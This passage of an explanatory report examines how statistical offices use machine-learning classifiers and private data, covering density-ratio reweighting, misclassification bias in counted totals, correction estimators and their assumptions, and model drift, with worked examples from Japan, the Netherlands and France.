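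Weighting can correct some of this. According to Changbao Wu, in the proceedings of the Istat workshop, it requires that every unit in the population have some chance of being in the data and that the units left out be missing at random, as in imputation. Wu notes that nobody can rigorously test these assumptions with the data themselves. Firms without a website do not meet the first assumption. An office can use small firms with websites to represent small firms without them, but it then has to assume that the two groups are alike.

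When a statistical office collects data from firms' websites, it can tell which firms are missing. Magdalena Six and Alexander Kowarik of Statistics Austria explain in the same proceedings how an office can start from its business register, search for each firm's site and confirm the match by the tax or registration number on the page. No such register exists for job vacancies. Some jobs are filled through acquaintances or a notice in the window, and no one knows how many. The count also depends on which job portals the office uses, and access to them is unstable. If a portal with a fifth of all advertisements blocks the office's software, the count can drop by up to 20% even though employers are hiring as before.

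### Reweighting an employment agency's records

Takada and Izumi (2025), in *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics*, tried to correct for the very large number of people missing from a private data source. Japan's labour ministry publishes the share of job changers whose wage rose by more than 10%, but only six to 13 months after the job changes. The country's largest private employment agency has its customers' wages the next day, but it handles fewer than 5% of job changes. Its customers were about 31 years old on average in late 2018, compared with 40 for all full-time job changers, and 79% had a degree, compared with 35%.

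The study gives each agency record a weight called a density ratio:

w(x) = p_official(x) / p_agency(x)

The weight for a person with characteristics x is the share of people with those characteristics in the official survey, divided by their share in the agency's data. Suppose education is the only characteristic used, and graduates make up 35% of the survey and 79% of the agency's data. A graduate's weight is then 35/79 = 0.44 and a non-graduate's is 65/21 = 3.10. If 40% of the agency's graduates and 25% of its non-graduates got a large raise, the overall share who got one is 36.9% unweighted and 30.3% weighted.

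The full version uses nine characteristics, including age, industry and the size of the old and new employer. These have too many combinations to count. If the office estimated the two distributions separately, a small error in the denominator could make a weight very large. Takada and Izumi therefore estimate the ratio directly, as a sum of bell-shaped curves with heights chosen to bring the sum as close as possible to the true ratio. Official records for the current half-year are not available yet, so they use the records from a year earlier, scaled to a forecast of how many people changed jobs through each channel. In some versions, they also train a model on the weighted agency records and use it to predict raises for the people in the official records.

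The weighting assumes covariate shift, which means that the mix of people differs between the two sources but people with the same characteristics have the same chance of a raise. This is doubtful here because employers pay the agency a fee for each hire, so its customers are people whom firms want enough to pay extra for. Takada and Izumi accept this and multiply the weighted result by a constant, β. If the weighted records gave 33% on average in the past and the official figure was 30%, β is 0.91. The correction allows for a difference between the two groups but assumes that it stays the same. A recession could change it, just when people would most want an early figure. The slow survey also has to continue, because β is calculated from past official figures.

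The test covered 11 half-years up to 2018 and used the published official figure as the truth. These are the average errors, in percentage points, with β calculated only from earlier periods:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Last available official figure, adjusted by the trend in the agency's data | 2.55 |
| Density-ratio weights | 1.82–1.85 |
| Weights plus a trained model (12 versions) | 1.60–2.00 |

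Most of the gain came from the weights. The 1.60 is the best of 12 attempts and probably overstates the method's performance slightly. Only six of the 12 were significantly better than the simple adjustment at the 5% level. The study also did not test the simplest alternative, repeating last year's official figure without using the agency's data. Weighting clearly improves the agency's data, but without that comparison it is less clear how much the data add.

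### Regular and experimental figures

Offices label published figures "experimental statistics" while they are still developing or assessing the method. The label is not always a reliable guide to how much an official figure depends on a model. Statistics Poland lists its satellite crop system under experimental statistics, yet results from the system appear in its regular releases. Its *Spring assessment of the condition of agricultural and horticultural crops in 2026* (2026) includes satellite estimates of sown area alongside the judgement of field appraisers, and puts the area of basic cereals at about 5.6 million hectares. Its *Result estimate of the main agricultural and horticultural crops in 2025* (2025) used satellite images to forecast yields of maize, winter wheat and rapeseed, and relied on experts for the rest.

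Statistics Canada's crop yield model has supplied published estimates since 2015. The UNECE project had four image pilots. Australia's, which was 96.9% accurate, had moved to production by 2021, while those in Mexico, the Netherlands and Switzerland were still trials. Takada and Izumi mention that Estonia replaced its travel survey with mobile phone data because of budget limits, and that Switzerland, Norway and the Netherlands have worked to use retailers' sales records in their price statistics. These records suit a price index well because it tracks the prices of what shops sell, and a chain's files cover all of its sales.

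The AIML4OS maps, the solar panel counts and the Japanese estimates are research, and no office publishes them as official figures. Monica Pratesi of Istat writes that experimental statistics need a rigorous evaluation of quality before they can become official, and that measuring the uncertainty of the data is harder than producing them. The Polish crop table, for example, gives each area to the nearest hectare, with an F-score but no margin of error.

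## Why an accurate classifier can give a wrong total

The solar panel classifier labelled 90% of its test images correctly, but counting its detections in Bonn and Düren would have given a total nearly 12 times too high. Much more accurate classifiers also give wrong totals, though the error is usually smaller. An office that knows a model's error rates can estimate the error in the total before publishing it.

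### The expected count

Suppose an office wants to know what share of firms sell online. The true share, called the base rate, is 10%. The office's model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Among 1,000 typical firms, 100 sell online and the model finds 90 of them. It also wrongly includes 5% of the other 900 firms, which is 45. The office therefore counts 135 online sellers instead of 100.

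If α is the base rate, the general formula is

expected share = α × sensitivity + (1 − α) × (1 − specificity)

and in the example this gives 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135. The model is right about 945 of the 1,000 firms, or 94.5%, but the office would publish a share of 13.5%, which is more than a third too high. The model makes mistakes less often with firms that don't sell online, but there are nine times as many of them.

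Lower error rates reduce the problem but do not remove it. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 100,000 companies, of which 10,000 are webshops. A model that misses 1% of the webshops and wrongly includes 0.5% of the other companies classifies 99.45% of the companies correctly. Its expected count of webshops is 9,900 + 450 = 10,350, which is 3.5% too high.

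The error can also reverse a ranking. *Misclassification Bias in Statistical Learning* (Meertens, 2021) gives an example in which 66 million people will vote for candidate A and 74 million for candidate B. A model that predicts votes from tweets classifies about 93% of A's voters and 87% of B's correctly, or nearly 90% overall. It will count about 0.93 × 66 + 0.13 × 74 = 71 million votes for A and 69 million for B, and so predict the wrong winner.

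### Why a larger population does not help

Classifying more cases reduces the random error of the count but not its bias. If the model's mistakes are independent of one another, the standard error of the counted share is

√[(α × sens × (1 − sens) + (1 − α) × spec × (1 − spec)) / N]

where N is the number of cases classified and sens and spec stand for sensitivity and specificity. For the online sellers, this is 0.72 percentage points with 1,000 firms and 0.02 points with a million. The bias is

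bias = (1 − α) × (1 − spec) − α × (1 − sens)

which is 4.5 − 1.0 = 3.5 points in both cases, because N does not appear in the formula. With a million firms, an office that considered only the random error would publish a 95% interval of about 13.46% to 13.54% around a true value of 10%.

### When the errors cancel

The bias is zero when the model wrongly includes as many cases as it misses, so that sensitivity equals precision. For given error rates, this happens at only one base rate:

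α = (1 − spec) / [(1 − spec) + (1 − sens)]

For the model of online sellers, that is 0.05/0.15, or one third. At any other base rate the same model gives a biased share:

| True share | Expected share of predictions | Bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | +4.9 |
| 10% | 13.5% | +3.5 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 50% | 47.5% | −2.5 |
| 90% | 81.5% | −8.5 |

The model therefore makes the share look closer to a third than it is. It also understates changes over time. If the share of online sellers rises from 10% to 15%, the expected estimate rises from 13.5% to 17.75%, so growth of 50% appears as 31%. Scholtus and van Delden (2020), in *On the accuracy of estimators based on a binary classifier*, are less concerned about changes than about levels. When a share changes slowly, the biases in the two periods are nearly equal and mostly cancel in the difference, although its standard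 error is about 1.4 times that of a single share. This reasoning suits a slowly changing series, but a statistic on a new phenomenon may change quickly.

As in the earlier example of the nurses, improving a model can upset the balance between its two kinds of mistake. Scholtus and van Delden show this with police reports on cybercrime. Two people labelled a random sample of 1,718 reports from the 980,000 filed in 2016, and 168 of them (9.8%) concerned cybercrime. The researchers compared three sets of predictions for the sample, the last of them hypothetical:

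| Model | Found | Missed | Wrongly included | Accuracy | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 133 | 35 | 33 | 96.0% | −0.12 |
| Retrained by type of crime | 139 | 29 | 51 | 95.3% | +1.3 |
| Hypothetical | 136 | 32 | 14 | 97.3% | −1.0 |

The hypothetical model is better than the basic one at recognising cybercrime and at rejecting other crime, but the error in its total is about eight times as large. The retrained model was a real attempt to improve the figures for separate types of crime. It made the error rates more even across those types, but it made the estimate of the national share less accurate.

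The basic model's tiny bias may be partly luck. It made 68 mistakes in the sample, and chance could easily change the difference between the numbers of the two kinds of mistake by about eight, or 0.5 percentage points. Its real bias could therefore be close to one percentage point in either direction. The retrained model's bias of 1.3 points is harder to explain by chance.

### Five ways to estimate the share

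An office can correct the count if it has a test set with known answers. Kloos, Meertens and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Correction Methods to Reduce Misclassification Bias*, compare five estimators of a base rate. For the online sellers, a test set of 1,000 randomly chosen firms would typically look like this:

| | Predicted: sells online | Predicted: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True: sells online** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
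| **True: does not** | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| **Total** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Suppose that the model has also classified every firm in the country and counted 13.5% as online sellers. The five estimates are as follows:

1. **Labelled sample alone.** The office ignores the model and uses the share of online sellers in the test set, 100/1,000 = 10%.
2. **Counted predictions.** It publishes the 13.5%.
3. **Subtracted bias.** It estimates the bias with the formula above and subtracts it. The formula requires the true share, which the office does not know, so it uses 13.5% instead. The estimated bias is then 0.865 × 0.05 − 0.135 × 0.10, or about 3.0 points instead of 3.5, and the corrected share is 10.5%.
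4. **Misclassification estimator.** It solves the formula for the expected share to find α:

   (counted share + spec − 1) / (sens + spec − 1) = (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 10%

5. **Calibration estimator.** It looks at what the predictions are worth. Of the firms predicted to sell online, 90/135 = 66.7% really do, and so do 10/865 = 1.2% of the others. Applied to the whole country, this gives

   0.135 × 0.667 + 0.865 × 0.012 = 10%

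The misclassification estimator uses the rows of the table and the calibration estimator uses the columns. If the error rates are known, both methods give the exact true share. In practice, the office estimates these rates from a limited number of test cases, and errors in the estimates affect the two methods very differently.

### How the estimators compare

Kloos and colleagues derived the bias and variance of all five estimators and calculated the root mean squared error, which has the same unit as the share itself. They assumed 1,000 test cases and a population of 300,000. The last column of this table applies their formulas to the online sellers:

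| | Weak classifier | Very common category | Online sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 98% | 10% |
| Specificity / sensitivity | 60% / 70% | 94% / 97% | 95% / 90% |
| **Error in percentage points:** | | | |
| Labelled sample alone | 1.58 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Counted predictions | 5.00 | 2.82 | 3.50 |
| Subtracted bias | 3.81 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Misclassification estimator | 5.00 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
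| Calibration estimator | 1.51 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

With the weak classifier, counting and the misclassification estimator both have an error of 5.00 points. The count hardly varies but is 5 points too high on average. The misclassification estimator is almost unbiased, but it divides by sens + spec − 1, which is only 0.3, so a sampling error of 1.5 points becomes one of 5 points. If the model were no better than guessing, the divisor would be zero and the estimator would be undefined.

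The calibration estimator does best in all three columns, but with the weak classifier it barely improves on the labelled sample. An office could reduce the error from 1.58 to 1.51 points by labelling about 100 more cases and not using a model at all. The 300,000 predictions are therefore worth about 100 hand-labelled cases. To a close approximation, the variance of the calibration estimator is

α(1 − α)/n × (1 − r²)

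where n is the number of test cases and r is the correlation between true and predicted categories. The first part is simply the variance of the labelled sample. For the weak classifier r² is 0.09, so the model removes 9% of it. For the online sellers r² is 0.56, and 1,000 test cases with the model are worth about 2,260 without it.

This comparison still favours the model somewhat, because it leaves out the work of labelling the training cases. Suppose the office labelled 5,000 random firms, trained the model on 4,000 and tested it on 1,000. Using all 5,000 labels directly, without a model, would give an error of 0.42 points, compared with 0.63 for the calibration estimator. Cross-validation largely solves this problem by using every labelled case for testing as well as training, which would reduce the calibration estimator's error to about 0.28 points. The comparison also changes if training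 labels already exist from past years, as they often do in occupation coding.

An office with a weak model may as well use the estimate from its labelled sample if it only needs to publish a single national share. Scholtus and van Delden point out that offices usually want more than a single share, such as a breakdown by background characteristics, for which the sample is too small.

Kloos and colleagues prove that the calibration estimator has a smaller error than the misclassification estimator whenever the test set is reasonably large and representative. They also find that the labelled sample alone is best when the test set is small and the model is close to guessing. When the model's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel, it is best to count the model's classifications or subtract the estimated bias from that count, because a correction would add noise to a figure that is already about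 right. However, the office has to use the same test set to check whether the mistakes cancel, and the cybercrime example shows how uncertain the answer can be even with well over a thousand cases.

Very small test sets can produce impossible totals. In another example from Meertens and colleagues, a model classifies 10 of 100 companies as webshops, and ten test cases suggest a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. The misclassification estimator then gives a share of (0.10 − 0.40)/0.40 = −75%, or minus 75 webshops. The estimated specificity must be wrong, because a model that wrongly flagged 40% of ordinary companies would have flagged far more than ten. Meertens and colleagues therefore propose a Bayesian version, which starts from a range of plausible error rates and excludes those that imply an impossible total. On Dutch companies' tax returns, it had a smaller mean squared error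 than existing methods. The calibration estimator always gives a share between 0% and 100%, because it is a weighted average of two shares.

### What the corrections assume

All the corrections need a test set that represents the population. Data scientists often build one with equal numbers of members and non-members instead, as in the solar panel study. If the office tested its model on 500 online sellers and 500 other firms, 94.7% of the firms predicted to sell online would do so, and so would 9.5% of the rest. The calibration estimator would then give 0.135 × 0.947 + 0.865 × 0.095 = 21%, which is worse than no correction. The misclassification estimator would still give 10%, because it uses the two error rates separately and the mix of test cases doesn't affect them. The calibration estimator does depend on that mix, so it also loses its advantage if the base rate changes after the office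 has drawn the test set.

An office can draw more test cases from one predicted category than from the other, as long as it draws them at random within each. This is useful when the model flags few cases and the office wants to know how many of those flags are correct.

Kloos and colleagues also assume that all cases in the same true category have the same chance of misclassification. But a model may recognise a large webshop more easily than a bakery that takes orders online. This does little harm to the national total if the test set is random, because the total depends only on the average error rates, which the test set gives. It matters much more for totals by region or industry. The test set's labels must also be correct, or the office will correct its figure towards the labellers' mistakes.

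### Subgroups and several categories

Breaking a figure down by region brings back the problem of different base rates. Suppose that 20% of firms in the capital and 2% of those in a rural region sell online, and the model has the same error rates in both:

| | Capital | Rural region |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 20% | 2% |
| Counted predictions | 22% | 6.7% |
| Calibration with national proportions | 15.6% | 5.5% |
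| Misclassification with national error rates | 20% | 2% |

Counting the model's predictions makes the capital's share of online sellers look about three times as high as the rural share, when it is ten times as high. The calibration estimator, the best method nationally, does not solve this, because a firm predicted to sell online is much more likely to actually do so in the capital than in rural areas. The office would have to calculate separate proportions for each region, with enough test cases in each. The misclassification estimator can use national error rates, but only if those rates are the same in both regions. It would also fail if the model tended to miss rural webshops because their websites are simpler.

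The same approach works for more than two categories. The office needs a table showing the chance that a case from each true category is assigned to each predicted one. Suppose that 1,000 health workers include 100 nurses, 300 care assistants and 600 others. If the model correctly classifies 80% of the nurses, but also classifies 10% of the assistants and 1% of the others as nurses, it will count 80 + 30 + 6 = 116 nurses. The misclassification estimator corrects the counts by inverting the whole table, whereas for two categories it only has to divide by one number.

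Correcting totals for the model's errors becomes impractical for detailed classifications. The 412 occupations in the British classification have 412 × 411 = 169,332 possible kinds of confusion, and a test set of a few thousand cases contains no examples of most of them. An office can still correct the totals of broad groups, or of a few occupations that the model often confuses.

### Totals and averages by subgroup

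Statistical offices also publish amounts by category, such as turnover by industry or income by level of education. Suppose that online sellers have an average turnover of €500,000 and other firms €100,000, and that the model's mistakes have nothing to do with turnover. The 135 firms that it counts as online sellers are 90 real ones and 45 others, with these results:

| | True | From predictions | Error |
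|---|---|---|---|
| Number of online sellers | 100 | 135 | +35% |
| Their total turnover | €50.0 million | €49.5 million | −1% |
| Their average turnover | €500,000 | €367,000 | −27% |

Total turnover is almost right because the few large firms that the model misses have about as much turnover as the many small ones it wrongly includes. Average turnover is far too low because those small firms are counted in the group. Correcting the number of firms therefore does not correct the total or the average.

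Industry codes in business registers contain errors of this kind, whether or not a model assigned them. Offices usually check the largest firms by hand and hope that errors among the rest don't matter much. Li, Scholtus and van Delden (2024), in *A method for estimating the effect of classification errors on statistics*, cite an earlier Dutch case study in which errors among small and medium-sized firms caused considerable bias in the turnover of some industries, because the turnover of firms wrongly included in an industry did not balance that of firms wrongly left out.

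Such a bias is hard to estimate because the formula contains the true totals, which the office does not know. If the office uses its own biased totals instead, its estimate of the bias is also biased, as with the subtracted-bias estimator above. The bootstrap, the usual simulation method, repeatedly adds random classification errors to the observed data and measures the effect. It also gives a biased estimate, and it requires known error rates.

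Li and colleagues treat each firm's true category as unknown and infer it partly from turnover. They describe turnover in each category with a mixture of bell-shaped curves. An algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each firm is to belong to each category and adjusting the curves and error rates to fit. They then use the fitted model to simulate the bias and variance of the published figure. The method does not need error rates in advance, though a small checked sample speeds it up. In simulations and in tests with the turnover of Dutch firms, it estimated the bias and variance more accurately than the bootstrap and one other method in nearly all conditions.

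The method covers only two categories and assumes that a firm's turnover does not affect its chance of misclassification. Offices that check their largest firms by hand violate this assumption, so they would probably need to treat those firms separately. The method must also work less well when turnover has a similar distribution in both categories, since turnover then provides little information about which category a firm belongs to.

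### Quantification methods

Computer scientists use the term "quantification" for estimating the share of each category rather than the category of each case. The five estimators above are among the simplest methods for it.

An office can add up the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions, which avoids the kind of rounding that made the Polish tourism totals worse. Scholtus and van Delden note that for many traditional models, such as logistic regression, this sum gives an unbiased total if the model's assumptions hold. The method therefore depends on the probabilities being right for the population in question, which the office still has to test.

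Another group of methods compares distributions of scores. The office looks at how the model's scores are spread among known members and known non-members, and finds the mix of the two that best reproduces the spread in the population. This uses more information than a count above a single threshold. Other methods calculate a corrected share at many thresholds and combine the results, so that the estimate depends less on any one threshold. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) presents a refined version of this approach, which generally beat other methods that correct a count and was competitive with those that compare distributions.

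Kloos (2021) also proposed a correction in *A new generic method to improve machine learning applications in official statistics* that has a smaller mean squared error than the existing ones in a wide variety of settings. Some researchers train neural networks to output each category's share directly. According to *Class-Conditioned Gaussian Mixture Modeling for Imbalanced Time Series Quantification* (2026), networks trained to classify single cases tend to give inaccurate shares for rare categories.

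These methods have practical drawbacks for a statistical office. Kloos and colleagues left direct estimation out of their comparison because it needs fairly large sets of labelled data, which are expensive. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that researchers have tested most quantification methods on only one kind of change, in which the shares of the categories shift and everything else stays the same. A method that produces only a national share does not assign codes to individual records, so an office cannot use it to build its other tables.

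### Corrections at Statistics Netherlands

Much of the research on these corrections comes from Statistics Netherlands. In 2017 the office wanted to publish a news article about a new estimate of online purchases from foreign webshops in the EU. A model had identified the webshops. Meertens recalls that the director-general, reviewing the draft, thought there must be "at least some form of measurement error". That remark led to the work on misclassification bias. The corrected estimate for 2016 had a standard error of 8% and was six times as high as earlier ones. Most of that difference probably came from using the sellers' tax returns instead of asking consumers, not from the correction.

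The memo *classificatiefouten vuurwapenanalyse* (Scholtus, 2022) describes a correction that changed the result. The office wanted to know how many of about 360,000 registered incidents involved a firearm. It had a rough label, an "educated guess", for 94,800 of them, and had trained a model on these guesses to classify the other 265,700. The guesses and the model's classifications together gave a total of 84,300 firearm incidents. Scholtus checked this total against a sample of 330 incidents that experts had tried to label. The experts could reach a verdict on only 222, in many cases because the files for the others were more than five years old and no longer accessible.

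By the experts' labels, the guesses had found 36% of the firearm incidents and the model 24%. In tests against the guesses, the model had looked good, with a sensitivity of 80% and a precision of 91%. Scholtus applied the calibration estimator:

| | Counted | Corrected | Standard error of corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with a guess | 30,000 | 38,557 | 5,961 |
| Incidents classified by the model | 54,300 | 101,185 | 13,804 |
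| Total | 84,300 | 139,741 | 15,036 |

Before the correction, the total had a standard error of 235, counting just the random part of the classification errors. The corrected total has a standard error more than 60 times as large, with a 95% interval of roughly 110,000 to 169,000. It is still much more accurate, because the original total was about 55,000 too low.

The correction assumes that the incidents the experts could not settle were like the others. If none of them had involved a firearm, the same calculation would give about 122,000, still far above the original count of 84,300. If all of them had, it would give about 161,000. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the original count was too low, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

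The model contributed very little to the corrected total. Of the incidents it classified, 52% of those flagged involved a firearm, but so did 35% of those not flagged. Nearly all the information came from the experts' labels, so labelling a few hundred more incidents would have improved the national figure more than a better match with the guesses. Scholtus gave similar advice for breakdowns by the suspect's age or sex. If error rates differ between groups, the office needs separate estimates for each, and probably a larger expert sample.

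## What happens when the population changes after training

An office that corrects its count for a model's errors relies on test cases from one period, but most official statistics come out every month, quarter or year. Labelling new cases costs money, so the office usually trains the model once, measures its error rates once and keeps using both. People want repeated statistics because they show changes in the population, but those changes also make the old training and test data unreliable.

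Customers soon complain when a company's spam filter stops working, but a statistical office gets no such complaints when its estimate of the share of firms selling online becomes inaccurate, because nobody else knows the true share.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the population, or in the relation between inputs and categories, after the office has trained the model. For a model that recognises online sellers from their websites, it can take three forms:

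- **The base rate changes.** More firms start to sell online, and their websites look like those of existing sellers. The model still finds 90% of the sellers and wrongly includes 5% of the other firms. This is called prior probability shift.
- **The mix of inputs changes.** Suppose that 34% of retailers and 4% of other firms sell online, and that retailers grow from 20% to 30% of all firms. The true share of online sellers rises from 10% to 13%, although a retailer is no more likely to sell online than before. This is covariate shift, which Takada and Izumi assumed when they reweighted the employment agency's records.
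- **The relation between inputs and categories changes.** Firms that take orders only by phone put an "order now" button on their websites. The word "order" used to point to an online shop and no longer does.

Puts and Daas give an example of a changed relation. An office measures the public mood by counting positive and negative words on social media, and the result shifts because people start to use one of the words in a different context.

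The three kinds of change often occur together. If restaurants start taking orders online, the base rate rises, the typical online seller becomes a different sort of firm, and the words on sellers' websites change.

### How the corrections respond to a new base rate

Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Output Quality of Official Statistics Based on Machine Learning Algorithms*, studied how prior probability shift affects the two main corrections. The shift biases the calibration estimator in the opposite direction to the change, and a larger test set does not remove this bias. The misclassification estimator also has a small bias, but it shrinks as the test set grows.

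The online sellers show why. In the test set, 10% of firms sold online, including 66.7% of those the model flagged and 1.2% of the rest. If the true share rises to 15%, the model counts 17.75%, and the two corrections give

calibration: 0.1775 × 0.667 + 0.8225 × 0.012 = 12.8%

misclassification: (0.1775 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 15%

The calibration estimator is too low because the 66.7% is out of date. With more sellers in the population, 76% of the flagged firms now sell online. The misclassification estimator uses only the sensitivity and specificity, which have not changed.

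The bias of the calibration estimator follows a simple rule:

bias = −(1 − r²) × change in the true share

Here r² is the squared correlation between true and predicted categories, 0.56 for the online sellers, so the estimator registers 56% of any change and misses the other 44%. The table shows the expected results for other true shares, always with the old test data:

| True share | Counted predictions | Calibration | Misclassification |
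|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3% | 7.2% | 5% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 15% | 17.8% | 12.8% | 15% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 15.6% | 20% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 21.1% | 30% |

Correcting with old calibration data can measure change less accurately than not correcting at all. When the true share rises by 5 percentage points, the uncorrected count rises by 4.25 points and the calibrated share by only 2.8.

Even so, the misclassification estimator is not always the better choice, because it varies more from one test set to another. Meertens and colleagues therefore calculated a decision boundary, which separates the conditions in which each method has the smaller mean squared error. For the online sellers, the misclassification estimator becomes better when the true share has risen by roughly this much:

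| Test cases | Rise in the true share |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points |

A larger test set reduces the random error of both methods but does not change the calibration estimator's bias, so the bias matters after a smaller change in the population.

The boundary can mislead an office that wants to measure change. For the weak classifier in the comparison by Kloos and colleagues, with 1,000 test cases, the calibration estimator has the smaller error until the true share has moved by about 5 points. But its r² is 0.09, so a rise of 5 points appears as a rise of less than half a point. It is more accurate mainly because its estimate stays close to the old figure, which an office could reuse without a model.

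An office can combine the two methods by calibrating the original level and correcting only the change in the count:

10% + (17.75% − 13.5%) / 0.85 = 15%

With 1,000 test cases, this estimate is typically off by about 0.7 points, compared with 0.9 for the misclassification estimator and 2.3 for the calibration estimator. Kloos also designed the 2021 correction for time series.

### Probabilities that remember the training data

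A model's probabilities depend on the share of positive cases in its training data, so adding them up does not avoid the problem. In the Istat workshop proceedings, Puts and Daas describe a model that uses businesses' websites to identify online platforms, which bring buyers and sellers together. They trained it on about 500 platforms and an equal number of other businesses, although they estimate that only 0.25% of Dutch businesses are platforms. The model overestimated the number of platforms, and the statistical office reduced the error by checking websites by hand and sending the companies a questionnaire.

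In tests with known shares, the models gave the right share only when it matched the share in the training data. Otherwise the estimate moved towards the training share. In the same way, even a model trained well on last year's data pulls this year's estimate towards last year's.

If the office knows the new base rate, it can adjust each probability by multiplying the odds:

new odds = old odds × (new base rate odds / old base rate odds)

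Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of platforms and non-platforms gives a website a 90% probability of being a platform, or odds of 9 to 1. If 0.25% of websites are actually platforms, the adjusted odds are 9 × 0.0025/0.9975 = 0.023, a probability of about 2%.

The office usually does not know the new base rate, since that is the figure it wants to publish. A standard solution is to start with a guess, adjust all the probabilities, take their average as the next guess, and repeat until the average stops changing. Puts and Daas developed a Bayesian correction for the same purpose. Like the misclassification estimator, the repeated adjustment works only if members and non-members of the category still look the way they did in the training data.

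### When the error rates change too

Suppose the true share of online sellers stays at 10%, but more firms add "order now" buttons and the model's specificity falls from 95% to 93%. The model then classifies 15.3% of firms as online sellers. With the old specificity, the misclassification estimator gives (0.153 − 0.05)/0.85 = 12.1%, so the office would report that online selling had grown by a fifth when it had not grown. The calibration estimator gives 11.2%, because it shrinks both real and false changes.

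When the base rate changes, error rates often change too. Firms that start selling online later may be smaller, use simpler websites or sell through someone else's platform, so the model may miss more of them. If sensitivity falls to 80% while the true share rises to 15%, the misclassification estimator gives 13.2%, which is not much better than calibration.

The office cannot tell from the count alone whether the true share or the model's accuracy has changed. The count is 17.75% if the true share has risen to 15% and the error rates are the same, but also if the true share is still 10% and specificity has fallen to 90.3%. Puts and Daas stress that an office must be able to distinguish real changes in behaviour from changes in how well the model detects it. The office needs new cases with known answers to do this.

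Recalibrating with new labels adds sampling error to the estimated changes. If the office labels 1,000 random firms every year and recalibrates, the estimated share has a standard error of about 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points each year. The errors in two years are independent, so the change between them has a standard error of about 0.9 points. With 200 new labels a month, each monthly change would have a standard error of about 2 points, making a monthly series too noisy to be useful. For such a series, it seems more sensible to use the same error rates for several months and check them with a larger sample once or twice a year.

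### The Dutch classifier of innovative firms

Statistics Netherlands has an unusually well-documented case of drift. Its innovation survey goes to about 10,000 companies every two years and leaves out those with fewer than ten workers. To include small companies and publish sooner, Daas and van der Doef (2021), in *Using Website texts to detect Innovative Companies*, trained a model to recognise innovative companies from the text of their home pages. From the companies that had answered the 2016 survey, they used the 2,529 innovative and 2,236 other companies with usable websites.

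The early versions were about 94% accurate, but many of their most informative words were two-letter strings, such as "nl" and "de", from email addresses and links. They would have classified a page containing only email addresses as innovative. When Daas and van der Doef removed two-letter words, accuracy fell to about 60%. They then added numerical descriptions of each word based on the words around it, which brought the accuracy of a logistic regression back to 93%. Two people also independently checked 1,000 small companies, and the model was right for 95% of them.

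After several months, the model classified fewer and fewer companies as innovative. A time series based on its classifications would have shown innovation falling in the Netherlands.

Daas and van der Doef first tried to retrain the model on new copies of the same companies' websites. The results were poor:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original websites | 93% |
| Same companies, 6 months later | 76% |
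| Same companies, 1 year later | 63% |
| Original data plus about 20,000 newly checked websites and 855 start-ups | 88% |

The 63% accuracy is not much better than the roughly 53% that would have come from calling every company in the original group innovative. About 285 of the websites had also gone offline within the year. Daas and van der Doef found that the missing texts were essential for an accurate model, which is a little worrying because they came from only about 6% of the companies. A model that loses so much accuracy when so few companies drop out may have relied on peculiarities of the original websites as well as on real signs of innovation. The labels were also dated, since they described what companies did from 2014 to 2016.

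Adding newly checked websites worked because they contained new words for innovation and more synonyms for the old ones. Increasing the number from 20,000 to 30,000 made no further difference. After corrections for misclassification and for websites with little or no text, the updated model estimated that there were 19,276 large innovative companies. The survey's figure was 19,916, with a margin of 680, so the two agree fairly well.

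The updated model could drift again. It gave its highest positive weight to the term "com", while "facebook" lowered a company's innovation score. If ordinary firms stop linking to Facebook, the model will score them as more innovative.

Daas and van der Doef recommend checking around 6,000 websites every six months and retraining the model if the results start to deviate. With 6,000 random websites, the office could estimate an accuracy of 88% to within about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points for 200 websites. If each check takes five minutes, a round takes 500 hours. Over two years the office would check 24,000 websites, more than twice the number of companies in its existing survey. The model can produce figures for small companies and neighbourhoods, but it is not obviously cheaper than the survey. The office also has to keep the survey, which supplies new labels every two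 years.

### Monitoring a model in production

Insee's model for assigning industry codes, in production since November 2022, was 89% accurate on historical data and 80% accurate on newer records that staff had coded by hand, according to Insee's *Retraining strategies for an economic activity classification model* (2024). Insee attributes the gap to drift, as new kinds of business appear and old ones change. Part of the gap may instead arise because the historical test labels come from the same files as the training labels, so a model that has learned the old coders' habits scores well on them. Insee considers its older labels to be of lower quality.

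The inputs also changed for an administrative reason. Insee's *Classification of business activities by machine learning* describes how an online one-stop shop replaced the paper-based centres where firms registered, and how the register moved to a new computer system at the end of March 2024. People may well word a description differently in a web form than on a paper form at a counter.

At Insee, software collects the model's predictions every day, and a dashboard shows how many descriptions arrive, what share the model codes automatically and the distribution of predicted codes in two periods. Staff also code a sample of recent registrations, which Insee uses to calculate the model's accuracy each month. Insee retrains the model twice a year, and can do so earlier if the dashboard shows an unusual shift, if companies repeatedly dispute their codes or if the coding rules change.

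The dashboard requires no labels and can quickly reveal a sudden event. It would have clearly shown the fall in automatic injury coding in 2020. But it can miss changes that offset each other. If the true share of online sellers falls from 10% to 8% while specificity falls from 95% to 93.2%, the model's estimate is 13.5% both before and after. Confidence scores can also miss a change. If a word from the training data changes its meaning, the model can still assign the old code with a high probability.

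A real change in the population can also set off an alarm. If the share of new firms classified as restaurants doubles, the model may be making more errors, or more people may be opening restaurants. An office that retrained its model automatically whenever the predictions shifted would therefore sometimes retrain in response to real changes that it was supposed to report. The international group that ONS coordinated had a project on whether objective criteria could trigger retraining, according to ONS Data Science Campus' *Leading international collaboration in machine learning for official statistics*.

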